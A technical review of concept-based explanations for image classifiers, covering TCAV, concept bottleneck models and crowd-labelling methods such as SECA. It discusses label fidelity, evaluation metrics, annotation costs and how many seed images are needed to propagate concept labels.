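# Extending Concept-Based Explanations from Human-Labelled Seed Images to Unlabelled Images

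## Concepts, concept scores and where human labels enter

A concept-based explanation of an image classifier identifies the concepts the classifier relies on. A concept is any property of an image that a person can name and recognise, such as stripes, a red cross or water in the background. The most direct way to find out which images contain a concept is for people to look at each image and judge whether the concept is present. Each such judgement is a concept label. A small team can label a few hundred images, but few projects can afford to label a million. The practical problem is to use a small hand-labelled set, the seed images, to get labels for all the other images by a cheaper method. These are called propagated labels, and how good they need to be depends on what the explanation uses them for.

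### Saliency maps and concepts

*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that separates ambulances from vans. An auditor might want to know whether the classifier recognises an ambulance by its red cross and flashing light or by something irrelevant, such as the blue sky behind it.

The traditional tool is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most for one decision. A common method takes the derivative of the "ambulance" score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Suppose the map highlights a blue patch above the windscreen that contains a flashing light and borders the sky. A viewer has to guess which of these features affected the score, and has to guess again for the next photograph. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, describe this as a gap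 between location and content, since the map shows where in the image the network detected a concept but not which concept it was.

People often misjudge which concept a network used when they look at its saliency maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The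 experiment covered only two saliency methods and an artificial task, but the workers had just two concepts to consider, and a real photograph of an ambulance contains dozens.

A concept explanation removes the guesswork but needs human labels. Methods differ a good deal in where they use those labels and how many they need.

### Example images for a concept vector

Kim and colleagues' alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), needs the fewest human labels. To test whether "flashing light" matters to the ambulance classifier, an analyst collects a few dozen photographs that show flashing lights and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the ambulance classifier and records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at some internal layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept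 vector $v$ is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the flashing-light activations.

The next step measures what happens to the prediction when the network's internal state moves a little way in that direction. Write $a(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into an "ambulance" score. The sensitivity of the prediction to the concept is the directional derivative

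$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, a nudge towards "flashing light" raises the ambulance score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of ambulance images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always pushes towards "ambulance", and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A meaningless direction would score 0.5 on average. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

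Thirty pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine, were enough to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. The human work is therefore light, and the random photographs need no labelling, though they do add noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that the same analysis may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of the concept vector shrinks roughly as $1/N$ with the number $N$ of random images, but the TCAV score may not become more stable as images are added. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity $S(x)$, and where $S(x)$ is close to zero, a tiny change in the vector can flip that sign. Schnoor and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, under which a sensitivity near zero counts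 as about one half. Averaging over repeated runs also helps.

### Labels for every training image

A concept bottleneck model needs far more human labels than TCAV. TCAV examines an existing classifier, whereas *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the concepts into the classifier. A network $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of predicted concepts (red cross present, flashing light present, blue sky absent), and a second, usually simple, function $f$ maps that list to the class. Everything $f$ receives about the image passes through the concept predictions, hence "bottleneck". If the model misses the flashing light, a user can correct that entry and see how the predicted class changes.

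Training the two stages together means minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Koh and colleagues also trained the stages one after the other, and independently. All three versions contain $c_{ij}$, the label for concept $j$ in image $i$, and the sum runs over every training image and every concept.

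The standard test bed is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which crowd workers judged 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. That required about 3.7 million judgements for a dataset that is small by current standards. Only one worker judged each image and the judgements were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. They kept 112 attributes. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say such models scale poorly because of the cost of annotation. They describe an alternative in which a model forms its own concepts from the class labels alone. This scales easily, but people must then work out what the concepts mean.

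### Written descriptions of salient regions

Balayn and colleagues collect human labels later, after the classifier has made its predictions. Their method computes saliency maps, has crowd workers describe in words what the highlighted regions show, and turns the descriptions into a table with one row per image and one column per concept. Ordinary statistics on the table then show which concepts, or combinations of concepts, go with the prediction "ambulance". These labels contain more information than the others, because "red cross" in a row means both that the cross is in the image and that the saliency map highlighted it. A blank can mean either that the image has no cross or that the cross is in a region the map did not highlight. Anyone who extends these labels to new images therefore has to decide whether a label should mean that the concept is present or that it is both present and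 highlighted.

### One image or many

All three methods produce two kinds of numbers. A per-image score describes one image: the sensitivity $S(x)$ in TCAV, the predicted concept in a bottleneck model, or a cell in the table of descriptions. A dataset-level score describes the classifier's behaviour across many images: the share of positive sensitivities in TCAV, the weight of a concept in $f$ in a bottleneck model, or the association between a column of the table and a prediction. A TCAV score of 0.8 for "flashing light" means that the sensitivity is positive for 80% of the ambulance images, but an auditor cannot tell from the score whether a particular image is among them.

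Dataset-level scores and explanations of individual images tolerate different labelling errors. If one propagated label in ten is wrong and the errors are random, the association between "red cross" and "ambulance" across the dataset will look somewhat too weak but will usually still be visible. Someone interested in a particular image, however, faces a one-in-ten chance that its label is wrong. Systematic errors are worse for the dataset-level score. If a labelling method marks a red cross on every ambulance because most ambulances have one, the association will look perfect only because of how the images were labelled.

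### Label fidelity and model fidelity

"Fidelity" has two meanings in this literature. Label fidelity is how well propagated labels agree with the labels people would give the same images. Model fidelity is how well an explanation describes what the classifier uses. Perfect label fidelity for "blue sky" on a million photographs would not, by itself, show whether the classifier uses the sky. Schnoor and colleagues make a related distinction within TCAV. The accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity scores show whether the network uses that concept for its prediction.

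In CUB, a photograph's concept labels often differ from what annotators saw in it. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models match the majority-vote labels on about 97% of concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared those labels with the original judgements of individual photographs and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They can differ because a bird's legs are hidden, for example, or because a female lacks the male's plumage. A model that reported exactly what the original annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the majority-vote labels, so a model that scores 97% must be getting many of its answers from the species.

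That is a failure of label fidelity, though the true gap is uncertain because the original judgements also contain mistakes. To test model fidelity, Saralajew and colleagues used a concept embedding model, a variant of the bottleneck that passes a list of numbers for each concept to the second stage instead of just a single score. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This lowered the concept score by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person who read only the concept scores could not have told why the prediction changed.

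### Embeddings and vision-language models

Most ways of producing labels with little human effort use embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, arranged so that similar images lie close together. Once trained, a network can embed any number of unlabelled photographs without human help, and a labelling method can then label a new photograph by how close its embedding is to those of the seed images. A linear classifier trained on embeddings to predict a label is called a linear probe, and the classifier behind a concept vector is one example. Vision-language models are trained on images paired with text. CLIP, the most widely used in this field, embeds images and phrases in the same space, so the similarity between a photograph and the phrase "a flashing light" can serve as a concept score without any seed images. Other models answer yes-or-no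 questions about an image directly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that such labels can differ considerably from those of experts, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that CLIP's scores may not reflect the concepts in an individual image. Even correct labels describe only the photograph. CLIP has no access to the ambulance classifier, so its labels are not evidence of what that classifier uses.

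### Measuring agreement, and the base-rate trap

To measure label fidelity, researchers compare propagated labels with human labels on images that the labelling method has not seen. Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is misleading when a concept is rare, as most concepts are. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the concept labels on CUB are positive, so a predictor that always answers "absent" is about 80% accurate.

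This problem shows up in precision and recall. Precision is the share of "present" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the predictor finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. The table compares the constant predictor with one that, on 1,000 labels, finds 150 of the 200 present concepts and wrongly answers "present" 150 times.

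| Measure | Always "absent" | Finds 150 of 200, with 150 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Accuracy can rank a constant predictor, which always reports the most common state, above a model that does detect the rarer ones. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.801 for a model that detects signs of pain in the faces of sheep, against 0.869 for a constant predictor, even though the model was the one that found sick animals. The model had the higher recall when averaged over the states, so that rare ones count as much as common ones, with 0.563 against 0.429.

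Accuracy can also understate real differences when most labels are "absent". When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. That is a gap of only 6 percentage points in accuracy, but the F1 scores were 0.77 and 0.92. The 82% agreement between the two sets of CUB labels is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because marking every concept "absent" would match the majority-vote labels about 80% of the time.

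Some published F1 figures are "macro" scores, which average the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent". A predictor that always answers "absent" does well on the second, so at a base rate of 20% its macro F1 is about 0.44, and a reported 0.5 is almost no evidence that a model can detect the concept.

All of these measures need a threshold above which a score counts as "present", but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of absent concepts that the predictor marks as present, at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. A constant predictor gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, whatever the base rate.

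Because an ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, it can look good for a very rare concept even when most of the positive labels are wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show a flashing light, and that a labelling method finds 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 10%. Those rates are a respectable point on an ROC curve, but the method returns 90 correct labels and 990 false ones, a precision of about 8%. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that researchers have proposed the precision-recall curve as more informative for imbalanced data. It is more informative for anyone who plans to use the positive labels one by one.

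## Collecting seed labels from a crowd: procedures, errors and hours

Mistakes in the human labels distort every measure of label fidelity. The number of mistakes depends on the collection procedure, including whether workers choose concepts from a list or type their own words, and whether they can see the whole photograph. In two such procedures, ordinary people described the parts of an image that a classifier used. Balayn and colleagues built theirs around saliency maps, and Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, built theirs around a guessing game.

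### From saliency maps to a table of concepts

Balayn and colleagues' method, SECA (semantic concept extraction and analysis), starts with a trained classifier and a random sample of the images it has classified. For each sampled image, SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of several slightly noisy copies, which removes some of the speckle seen in an ordinary gradient map.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then receive ten images with their maps. Wherever the map highlights something recognisable, a worker draws a box around it, types one word for what it is, and adds words for properties such as its colour or texture. For example, a worker might label a flashing light "light" and give it the attribute "blue". Three workers label each image, because few workers cover the whole highlighted area on their own. Workers choose their own words, so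 they can report concepts that nobody expected, but they also use different words for the same thing, such as "belly" and "stomach".

Software then merges the vocabulary. It corrects spelling and turns each word into an embedding, which places words with similar uses close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the words into groups (125 in the crowd experiment), and the word nearest the centre of each group becomes the name of the concept. Each concept becomes a column of the table. An object and its attribute also get a joint column, so a red cross is marked in the columns "red", "cross" and "red cross". An auditor can then check whether the cross matters or only its colour.

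For each column, a chi-square test checks whether the concept and the predicted class are independent. SECA keeps the concept if the p-value is below 0.05 and measures the strength of the association with Cramér's V. Because a concept column has only two values, the formula is simply

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n},$$

where $n$ is the number of images. $V$ runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the concept's presence is as closely tied to the class as possible), and Balayn and colleagues call it the typicality score. Suppose the classifier labels 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "van", and workers report a cross in 90 of the ambulances and 10 of the vans. Then $\chi^2$ is 96 and $V$ is about 0.57.

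The significance test is a weak filter. With 300 images and two classes, a concept passes with a $V$ of only about 0.11. One of SECA's tables had 78 concepts, so about four would pass by chance even if none were related to the class. Balayn and colleagues noticed that the doubtful concepts in their controlled tests all had values below 0.2. A cut-off of 0.2 is better, since chance alone would produce a $V$ that high in roughly one test in 1,900.

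Balayn and colleagues expect the test to keep annotation errors out of the results as well, but this works only for random errors. If workers spot a faint cross more readily on an ambulance than on a van, the error will easily pass the test.

SECA can also test combinations by adding columns for the absence of a concept and for pairs of concepts. It can extract longer rules with decision trees, but these tend to overfit when the table has 78 columns and only 300 rows.

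### Tests with planted biases

Nobody knows exactly which concepts an ordinary classifier uses, so Balayn and colleagues trained classifiers whose behaviour they could predict. They stamped text on 49,000 photographs of pedestrians, which a network had to classify as male or female. In the simplest version, they stamped a date on photographs of one sex and a date with a time on photographs of the other. SECA's top concepts were "hour" and "minute", with a $V$ of 0.93. When only the colour of the date differed, yellow or white, the top concept was "yellow year", with a $V$ of 0.96.

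In a harder version, identifying the sex required both the time and the city. Pictures of women had either a date alone or a date, time and city, while pictures of men had either a date and time or a date and city. SECA's highest-ranked concepts were the right pairs, such as "no city and no minute", with $V$ values of about 0.5. The maximum is 0.58, for a pair that occurs in half the pictures of one sex and in none of the other.

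Balayn and colleagues also tried biases that didn't involve text. They selected pictures so that every man faced the camera and every woman faced away. Hair then became the main concept for women, and neck and cheek for men. In another task, networks classified images of lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish). When the networks were fine-tuned on these three classes alone, water, grass and plates appeared among the concepts. This was expected, because the sharks are nearly all in the sea, the tench are often in an angler's hands on a grassy bank, and the lobsters are often on a plate.

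For comparison, Balayn and colleagues ran ACE, an automatic method that cuts images into patches and groups similar ones. The patches in most groups shared a colour. For the women facing away, ACE returned dark grey patches that could be hair or shirts, while SECA's list included "long hair" and "black hair". On the original pedestrian pictures, ACE picked out grey, which hardly distinguishes women from men because it was salient in 59% of the pictures of women and 68% of those of men. ACE needs no labelling, but a person has to interpret its patches afterwards. Balayn and colleagues did this themselves, keeping a concept if they could recognise it in at least five of a group's ten patches.

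These tests are good evidence for the saliency maps and the statistics, but they did not test the crowd. The researchers labelled the 300 images in each task themselves, and they knew which biases they had planted. They also inferred from a training accuracy close to 100% that each network had learned its bias, but a large network can reach that accuracy by memorising pictures. Balayn (2023) released images, saliency maps and manual annotations from the project in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*, so anyone testing a propagation method can use the annotated images as seeds.

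### How the crowd compared with trained annotators

To test the crowd, Balayn and colleagues gave workers the fish and lobster images and compared the resulting list of significant concepts with the list from their own annotations. Precision is the share of concepts on the crowd's list that were also on the researchers' list, and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd's list included. They repeated the comparison at three levels of descriptive detail.

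| Granularity | Examples of concepts | Precision | Recall | Average error in $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | lobster, background | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Medium | lobster claw, food | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Fine | lobster claw, tomato, rice | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

At the finest level, about half of the crowd's concepts had no match on the researchers' list, and the crowd's list lacked about four in ten of the researchers' concepts. Balayn and colleagues still conclude that the crowd's explanations were about as correct as their own. They attribute most of the gap to vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce". Some workers wrote "man head" or "boy head" and others "human head", and the clustering put these into two different groups, one of which then looked irrelevant. The program that matched the two lists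 compared word embeddings and often missed such pairs. The program that merged synonyms also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antennae with words about computer networks.

This explanation is plausible, but only a handful of examples support it. The perfect recall at the coarse level is weak evidence, because few concepts are left at that level and a crowd would almost certainly mention lobsters. The error in $V$ is large there because Balayn and colleagues merged only their own terms into coarser ones, so they compared "lobster" with the crowd's separate parts of a lobster.

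Some of the crowd's richer vocabulary may also be wrong. Balayn and colleagues count it as an advantage that workers named species such as muskellunge (a kind of pike) and carp, but the fish were supposed to be tench.

Settling this would require matching the lists by hand. Judges who did not know where each term came from could sort the unmatched terms into synonyms, finer or coarser descriptions, real omissions and mistakes. Recalculating precision and recall without the synonyms would show how much of the gap vocabulary explains. Having a second trained team label the same images would also help. If the two trained teams agreed no better than the crowd and the researchers did, the problem would be the free wording rather than the workers.

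Even then, the figures would not measure how often labels are correct for individual photographs, which matters for propagation. Two groups could both find that plates go with lobsters but disagree about many of the pictures.

### Why granularity matters

The granularity of the labels can change an audit's conclusion. With coarse labels, SECA mainly found that the fish classifier recognised lobsters by "lobster" and tench by "tench", which is true but not useful. With medium labels, SECA found that lobster claws, blue water and human body parts were associated with the predictions. Fine labels narrowed the body parts to faces, so a developer would know to add pictures of tench without anglers.

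Finer labels also divide the evidence for one object among several labels. Separate parts of the shark had $V$ values of about 0.65 or lower, below the background's 0.74, so an auditor might conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the sea. When Balayn and colleagues merged the parts into "shark", the combined label had a value of 0.83.

For seed images, this is an argument for collecting fine labels, because a program can later merge "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin" into "fin" but cannot split "fin" without going back to the image. But each fine concept appears in fewer seed images, so a propagation method has fewer examples to learn from. A sensible compromise would be to let workers type freely on a small batch, agree on a list of concepts, and have them label the rest from that list. Balayn and colleagues mention controlling the vocabulary as future work.

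### Labels from a guessing game

Bianchi and colleagues wanted labels for many layers of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network contains small pattern detectors called filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image the filter responds. A layer can have hundreds of feature maps, far too many for people to label, so their method groups them.

It first gives each feature map $A_k$ a weight $w_k$ that measures how much the map raises the score of the predicted class. It discards maps with low or negative weights and groups the rest by which region of the image they respond to. Each group $C$ becomes a single "cluster map":

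$$A_C = \frac{1}{w_C}\sum_{k \in C} w_k A_k, \qquad w_C = \sum_{k \in C} w_k.$$

The cluster maps, each multiplied by its weight $w_C$, add up to the same total as the weighted feature maps, so grouping loses nothing from that total. Discarding the weak maps does lose some of the weight, and in the experiment the remaining maps carried between 65% and 78% of a layer's weight.

People label the cluster maps by playing *Deep Reveal*, an online game. A player sees only the part of the photograph that the cluster map highlights and has to guess the class from a short list. If that is too hard, the player can uncover more of the picture, up to five times, but loses points for doing so. After guessing, the player types the features that revealed the class. The game hides the rest of the picture because people who can see a whole football pitch tend to write "soccer field" even if the network has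 responded only to the grass.

Software then merges similar labels, much as in SECA, and scores each one. A label's score rises with every player who used it and falls by 0.1 for each hint those players took. A label used only by players who guessed wrongly counts for a quarter as much. If two cluster maps in the same layer have the same top label, the method merges them. The finished explanation shows, layer by layer, which features the network detected in one photograph and how much weight each had. For a picture of a church, the features were "steeple", "cross" and "roof", and "steeple" was the most important.

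The game's rules also cause labelling errors, because players write down what helped them guess, which may not be what the map highlights. In the church picture, one map in a late layer covered mainly sky, but its labels were "steeple" and "cross". This is a bad mistake for an auditor because an audit should reveal irrelevant background, which rarely helps anyone guess the class. The merging software also left "cross" and "crucifix" as separate concepts, and players complained that they did not know the names of some things they saw.

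Bianchi and colleagues asked 165 people, 71% of them with a background in AI, to rate explanations from several methods on a seven-point scale, but did not measure how many labels were correct. Their explanations scored 5.8 for informativeness, against 5.0 for Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method. The two did not differ significantly on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. Such ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can be very confident about a saliency map they have misread, as Kim and colleagues' crowd workers were. Bianchi and colleagues also ran TCAV, a better check, on the top five labels for "tench", and all five concepts had high scores. One of them was "person", which suggests that this network, too, had partly learned to recognise tench by the angler.

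The game is poorly suited to labelling a large dataset because each new image needs more rounds. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 photographs and nine layers, which produced 1,954 cluster maps, or about 39 for each photograph, and recruited 210 players to label them. The groups of feature maps depend on the photograph, so a label on a map from one church does not carry over to the next church. At the same rate, ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would produce about 50 million maps. Bianchi and colleagues suggest labelling the network's filters instead, so that people would have to do the work only once.

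SECA's labels depend on the classifier because they cover only what its saliency maps highlight. If a developer retrains the classifier, the highlighted areas change and the old labels may no longer apply. Labels for everything visible in a photograph take longer to collect but remain valid for any classifier.

### What the labelling costs

SECA's workers took 28 minutes on average for a set of ten images, with a standard deviation of 11 minutes. With three workers per image, that makes

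$$3 \times \frac{28}{10} = 8.4 \text{ worker-minutes per image.}$$

A seed set of 300 images therefore takes 42 hours of work, which a crowd can finish in a day or two. All 49,000 pedestrian pictures would take about 6,900 hours, and ImageNet would take about 179,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, the seed set would cost 630 dollars and ImageNet about 2.7 million, excluding marketplace fees.

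The average covers work of uneven quality. Most of the workers who finished in under 15 minutes had made only one or two simple annotations per image, while the slower ones averaged 2.8. SECA drops annotations from workers who spend too little time, so each usable label takes somewhat more working time than the average implies. However, Balayn and colleagues found that precise boxes made little difference to the explanations, and a task without boxes would presumably be quicker.

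Experts cost more per hour but do not always need more time. *S-Chain* (2025), a dataset of brain scans, reports that three physicians spent 600 hours marking abnormal regions and writing short notes for 12,000 images, or three minutes per image. *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023) reports that a pathologist needed 5 to 10 seconds to describe a small patch of a tissue slide. At 10 seconds each, describing all 15 million patches in the collection would take about 40,000 hours.

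Actual payments are harder to find. For *WBCAtt+*, Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues (2026) paid an average of 0.17 Singapore dollars per image to label 11 attributes of white blood cells, such as the shape of the nucleus. That comes to about 1,750 Singapore dollars for 10,298 images, or 1.5 cents per label. The price was low because biomedical students did the labelling, as pathologists would have cost too much. The total excludes the time of the research scientists who reviewed every image and of the three pathologists who helped with doubtful cases.

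| Source | Work on each image | 300 images | 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balayn and colleagues | three crowd workers, boxes and words | 42 hours | 179,000 hours |
| *S-Chain* | physicians, marked regions and notes | 15 hours | 64,000 hours |
| *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* | one pathologist, brief description | 25–50 minutes | 1,800–3,600 hours |
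| Tsutsui and colleagues | students, 11 attributes from a list | 51 Singapore dollars | 218,000 Singapore dollars |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table, and a brief description still has to be converted into a set of concept labels. But even the slowest method is practical for 300 images, while a specialist using the fastest would need about a year to process a million.

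### What expert labels are worth

Because of these costs, projects limit their use of experts, and some of the ways they do this affect the labels. The students who labelled blood cells knew each cell's type and could use it as a guide, for instance by assuming that a healthy lymphocyte has no multi-lobed nucleus. When different annotators relabelled 1,000 images, 96.1% of the labels agreed. Some of that agreement may come from the cell type rather than the image, much as the species determines many of the labels in CUB.

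For *DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues, 2025), four dermatologists divided 5,450 photographs of skin conditions among themselves, and a colleague checked a random 10–15% of each one's share. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters for rare concepts because two annotators who each mark a concept at random in 20% of images will agree 68% of the time. Checking a sample takes far less labelling than SECA's three workers per image and still gives an estimate of the error rate, although most of the errors stay in the data.

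Another way to save labelling time is to reuse labels that experts have already made. The best-known set in dermatology is SkinCon, for which dermatologists judged 48 concepts in 3,230 photographs from a collection of 16,577. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined SkinCon with three other datasets into 20,411 records. Two of the four datasets already had labels in SkinCon's vocabulary. For the others, a language model extracted concepts from written captions. Captions tend to mention only what is present, so when a concept is missing from a caption, it may be absent from the image or the writer may have left it out. SECA's blank cells are ambiguous in a similar way.

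Expert labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, compared SkinCon's labels for light and dark skin with the same disease. The odds that dermatologists had marked erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high for dark skin. For example, if they marked it in half of the photographs of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those of dark skin. Some of the difference could be real, but Li and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that redness is harder to see on dark skin. Experts also disagreed about redness in general. Among 643 photographs that SkinCon marks as having no erythema, captions checked by other dermatologists mention it in 188.

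A model that Li and colleagues trained on these labels repeated the pattern on photographs it had not seen, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Any method that learns from seed labels can pass on their errors, and more images will not correct them. Automatic error detection did not help much either. Li and colleagues tried three methods that use a trained model to find suspicious labels, and these ranked the 188 photographs above the rest with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Ranking photographs by how common erythema is in each disease gave 0.72. The model had learned from the same labels, so it may have reproduced many of their mistakes. A second dermatologist would be a more independent check, but one who works from the same photograph may miss the same redness.

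## What a few hundred labelled images can and cannot show

Labelling a seed set of 300 images takes about 42 hours of crowd work, and for some questions those labels are all an auditor needs. For example, a random sample can show whether red crosses generally go with the prediction "ambulance". A sample is much less useful for questions about particular images or rare concepts, because it may not include any of the relevant images.

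### How many images SECA needed

Balayn and colleagues tested how SECA's results depend on the number of labelled images. For each task they labelled 800 images and randomly set aside 400 as a reference. They drew subsets of 20 to 400 images from the other 400, computed the significant concepts for each subset and compared them with those of the reference set. They repeated this ten times.

About 100 images were enough to recover the concepts with a Cramér's V above 0.4, and about 300 recovered nearly all of those above 0.2. The mean absolute error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300.

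These results are close to what the chi-square test alone would predict. A concept's $\chi^2$ is $nV^2$, so a concept with half the V needs about four times as many images to pass the test. In a task with two classes, a concept with a true V of 0.4 should pass about 98% of the time with 100 images. At a true V of 0.2, it should pass 52% of the time with 100 images and 93% of the time with 300. At 0.1, it should pass only about half the time, even with 400 images. This may be why *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), the master's thesis behind SECA, reports that 400 images recovered only 60% to 80% of all the reference concepts, including weak ones.

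The thesis and the later paper differ on how the subsets were drawn. Soilis describes drawing them from all 800 images. If so, about half of each subset would also have been in the reference set, which would make the agreement look better than it was.

Soilis and a supervising doctoral student labelled these images themselves instead of using crowd workers, with one person labelling all the images for each task. The same person's habits therefore affected both the subset and the reference set, so the error of 0.026 reflects only the choice of images. The average error in V between the crowd's fine-grained labels and the researchers' own was 0.18, about seven times as large. Even allowing for mismatched vocabulary, a team with 300 labelled images would probably gain more from better labels than from more images.

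### Why the size of the collection hardly matters

Suppose a concept is present in a share $p$ of a large collection. In a random sample of $n$ images, the 95% margin of error for that share is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The formula does not include the size of the collection. With 300 labelled images, the margin is at most 5.7 percentage points whether the collection contains one million images or one billion. For a collection of 10,000, the maximum is slightly smaller, at 5.6 points.

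The same reasoning applies to differences between classes. In the earlier example, workers reported a cross in 90 of 150 ambulances and 10 of 150 vans. The difference is 53 percentage points, with a margin of about 9, so the association is clear, and labelling another million images would only make the estimate more precise. The sample must be random, however. Photographs from an image search, or the first 300 files in a folder, could differ from the collection in ways that a formula cannot correct.

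*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) used a sample in this way. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, background or lighting, made it different. They labelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set but only 12,000 random images from the training set, less than 1% of it. Each factor was about as common in the training sample as in the validation set. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test whether the sample represents the training set, because nobody labelled the rest of that set.

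Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the same labels to study 2,200 models. For a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, unusual texture, occlusion and subcategory (such as an unusual breed of dog) were each about twice as common among the model's mistakes as among all images. These dataset-level scores required no propagated labels.

Concept vectors also depend on the number of examples, not the size of the collection. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the simplest kind, the difference between the average activations of the concept images and the random images, follows the $1/N$ decline in variance most closely. Once analysts have the vector, they can calculate the sensitivity of every image without further labelling.

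### Concepts that the sample misses

The chance that $n$ random images all lack a concept with base rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the concept at least once, this must be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Share of images with the concept | Chance that 300 images contain none | Images for a 95% chance of one sighting | Crowd work at SECA's rate |
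|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 30 | 4 hours |
| 1% | 5% | 300 | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 74% | 3,000 | 420 hours |
| 0.01% | 97% | 30,000 | 4,200 hours |

An auditor who finds no watermark in 300 images can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of the images in the full dataset have one. In ImageNet's training set, 1% is 12,800 images.

One image containing a concept is also too little evidence to estimate how common the concept is. Even if 3 of 300 images contain it, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. To estimate a share of 1% to within a fifth of its value, a team would need to label about 9,600 images, which would take about 1,300 hours.

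SECA's typicality score makes rare concepts harder still to notice. Suppose a concept occurs in a share $q$ of one class and never in the other, and the classes are the same size. Then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}},$$

and V reaches 0.2 only if $q$ is about 8% or more. Soilis gives the example of red hair, which annotators marked in 4% of the pictures of women and none of the pictures of men. Its V was 0.12, so Soilis treated it as an outlier. The cut-off of 0.2 removes any concept this rare, even one that occurs in only one class. More images would not help, because V would stay the same. An auditor who cares about rare concepts should also check how often the classifier predicts each class when the concept is present.

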